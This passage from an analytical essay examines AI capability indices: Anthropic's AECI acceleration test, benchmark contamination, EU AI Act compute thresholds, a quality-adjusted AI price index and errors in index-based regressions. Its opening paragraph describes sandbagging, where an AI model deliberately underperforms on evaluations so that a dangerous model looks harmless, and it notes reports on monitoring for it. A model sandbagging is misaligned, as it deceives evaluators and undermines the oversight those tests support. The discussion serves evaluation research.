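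Deliberate cheating is also possible. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over, according to Issues in Science and Technology. An AI model might deliberately underperform on a test without instructions from its developer. This is called sandbagging, and it would make a dangerous model look harmless. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 within the company found no sandbagging, although the company also reports weak evidence that this model may be harder to monitor than earlier ones.

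### Capability indices in risk reports

Anthropic already uses a capability index in decisions about risk. Its safety policy sets a threshold for the automation of AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve such automation. For the second condition, the company checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

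In April 2026, Anthropic introduced the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To detect acceleration, Anthropic divides the index's recent rate of increase by its earlier rate. This ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier AI models marked the start of the recent period.

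Most of that range is above two, but Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. The cause of the steeper trend cannot be determined from the index alone. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that AI had not significantly helped them make those advances. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, partly because testing ideas also requires compute.

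Anthropic was right to look for the cause outside the index. But outsiders cannot check much of what it found, and the company says the interviews are the evidence it is least able to substantiate in public.

Gains specific to the benchmarks can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose capability first rises by 10 points a year and then by 20, while preparation for the benchmarks adds 4 points a year throughout. The ratio is 24/14, or about 1.7, although capability is growing twice as fast. If capability instead rises by 10 points a year in both periods, but preparation adds 2 points a year in the first and 14 in the second, the ratio is 24/12, or 2, although capability has not accelerated.

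The AECI uses benchmarks that Anthropic regularly tracks, which are probably among those that influence its training decisions. Anthropic calculates error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much a score depends on particular benchmarks, but an advantage that a model has on all of them would appear in every refit.

The choice of benchmarks may also have affected the April result. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports outside estimates that put Mythos on the trend of Epoch AI's public index, but it was above trend on the AECI. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the jump was a one-off and that progress had since continued at about its earlier rate.

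It would be hard to base a legal limit on such scores. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 an AECI of 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0) and Mythos 5 an AECI of 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5). A limit of 160 would fall between the two scores, but both intervals include it, so the data do not show which side either model belongs on. Anthropic also refits the whole index when it adds new models, so an old model close to the limit could cross it without having changed.

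A small gain on the index can also come with a larger gain in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an unreleased AI model that scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 but was noticeably better at many internal tasks.

Google DeepMind faces the same question of cause. In October 2026, it reported no significant acceleration of AI research and development overall. In November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent gains (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The two statements may be compatible, since AI can contribute a lot to research without making the whole process much faster. Higher scores alone would not show how much of the gains came from AI's help.

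### Compute and benchmarks in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, this class includes models with high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Regulators are to assess these capabilities with technical methods that include benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

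The European Commission can also designate AI models individually, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. In a MIMIC model, the first three would be causes and the benchmark results would be indicators. The number of users is neither, but it affects how much harm an AI model could do. The Act gives no weights for combining the criteria, so the Commission has to use judgement.

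Compute is harder to manipulate than a test score, because a developer who wants to stay below the limit has to give up some training. But the limit gives developers a reason to look for methods that achieve more with the same compute. If they succeed, AI models just below 10²⁵ operations will become more capable than past data would suggest. Benchmarks could reveal this, unless developers also try to keep their scores low. They might do so because a provider whose AI model exceeds the compute limit may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and low scores would support that argument.

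Issues in Science and Technology recommends that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone shows that it still works. Regular expiry would at least force regulators to re-estimate how scores relate to capability after developers had adapted to a rule, though it would not let them predict how developers would adapt.

### A price index for AI

Economists also need capability scores to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average list price per token of the AI models that Zhu could match to benchmark scores rose by 0.07 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 7%. But the models on sale also became more capable. An index that tracks the price of each existing model fell by only 0.07 a year, because it misses most of this improvement, which comes with new models.

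Zhu instead regresses log prices on capability to find out how much more a buyer pays for a more capable AI model. The change in price at constant quality is then

change in average log price − (slope of log price on capability × rise in average capability)

In Zhu's main analysis, the second term is about 0.58 a year, so the result is 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51, a fall of about 40% a year. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.11 to 0.89. These are list prices per token, and the data do not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell.

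Ten benchmarks, called anchors, link older and newer AI models on Zhu's capability scale. Zhu could test nine of them for changes over time, and six related differently to capability in newer models than in older ones, as would happen if test questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998). But in a version of the analysis that ignores the uncertainty in each capability score, it reduced the estimated price decline from 59% to 32% a year (0.89 to 0.38 in natural logs).

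The difference arises because the price index depends on the distances between AI models, which a ranking does not contain. If newer AI models have an unfair advantage on the anchors, the estimates will overstate both the rise in capability and the fall in the quality-adjusted price. However, the six benchmarks might also have behaved differently because newer AI models really had improved most in those subjects, so the lower figure is not necessarily right. Developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks, which is another reason for caution.

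This matters for official statistics because economists have proposed experimental measures that would use benchmark scores to adjust software prices for quality. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does not adjust software prices this way in its consumer price index.

### An index as an explanatory variable

Many studies could use a capability index as an input, for example to explain how much time AI saves workers. Millimet and Paloyo examine regressions of this kind, in which an index replaces a latent variable:

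r = bη + cx + e

Here r is the outcome, x is another explanatory variable and e is everything else that affects r. Even if a regression with the true η would recover both b and c, no weighted sum of the indicators guarantees consistent estimates of both. The index misses part of η, and if x is correlated with that part, the regression attributes some of the effect of η to x.

In the four-benchmark example, suppose that x is log compute and that time savings depend only on capability, so b = 1 and c = 0. If the researcher replaces capability with the average score, the regression gives 0.8 for b and 0.1 for c, so compute seems to save workers time in some way other than through capability. Rescaling the index by a factor of 0.8 corrects b but leaves c at 0.1.

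Millimet and Paloyo describe two exceptions to their result. In the first, x has no remaining link with the latent variable once the indicators are known, which is unlikely unless x comes from an experiment. In the second, a special kind of error in the index exactly offsets the problem. They consider this kind of error generally incompatible with a weighted sum of indicators.

A MIMIC index can have errors of this second kind because it also includes the causes. Without steering, using it in the regression gives the correct b = 1 and c = 0. With steering, the fitted index gives too little weight to the scores and too much to compute, and the regression gives b = 1.07 and c = −0.11. The wrong causal coefficient in the index would lead a researcher to conclude falsely that, at equal capability, AI models trained with more compute save workers less time.

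The theorem concerns what an index can guarantee, and the errors in practice may be small. With sixteen equally good benchmarks instead of four, the average score would give 0.94 for b and 0.03 for c. But adding benchmarks only helps with errors that are uncorrelated across them. Millimet and Paloyo expect errors to be correlated in most applications, and training for several benchmarks at once would make them so.

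The usual methods of choosing weights can add to the problem. In one example, two indicators measure a latent variable with a variance of 1, and their error variances are 0.5 and 4. The first principal component of the raw scores gives the noisier indicator almost four times as much weight as the better one, but the best prediction of the latent variable would give it only about an eighth as much. Standardizing the indicators first reduces the excess weight on the noisier one but doesn't eliminate it.

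None of this applies when the index is itself the quantity of interest. If a law regulated every AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, compute would define the regulated class rather than imperfectly measure something else. But the AI Act has a measurement problem because it uses compute as a sign of high-impact capabilities.

### One benchmark or expert judgement

The best argument for using an imperfect index is that the alternatives are often worse. In the time-saving example, a researcher who used one benchmark instead of the average of four would get 0.5 for b and 0.25 for c, both further from the truth. Single benchmarks also have gaps and saturate, and Zhu adds that any one of them would pass its defects on to the price index. Anthropic, for example, has stopped running many of its automated tests of AI research ability on new models because recent models had already beaten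 the best human results.

Expert judgement can account for things that no benchmark measures, but it is not necessarily more reliable than an index. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of its staff about their use of AI. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. An index at least has a stated method, and if the scores are public, outsiders can recalculate it with other benchmarks or weights.

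The summary is also fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes general capability plus noise as a good approximation of benchmark scores. It also finds a weaker second pattern, which mainly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models from others. An index that leaves out this pattern may mislead someone choosing between two models for a task on which they differ.

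Issues in Science and Technology objects that a single score hides trade-offs, such as a safety improvement that makes an AI model's decisions harder to understand. It recommends using several measures that constrain one another. For example, a company that screens job applicants by computer might check separately whether the system finds suitable candidates, selects different groups at equal rates and works equally well over time. The objection is strong against letting one number decide whether an AI model is safe, but weaker against using an index to decide which models need closer examination, as Anthropic did when it interviewed its researchers because of the steeper trend. In that use, a false alarm leads to some extra investigation. Failing to flag a model that needs examination is more serious, and it becomes more likely if the developer under examination also chooses the benchmarks.
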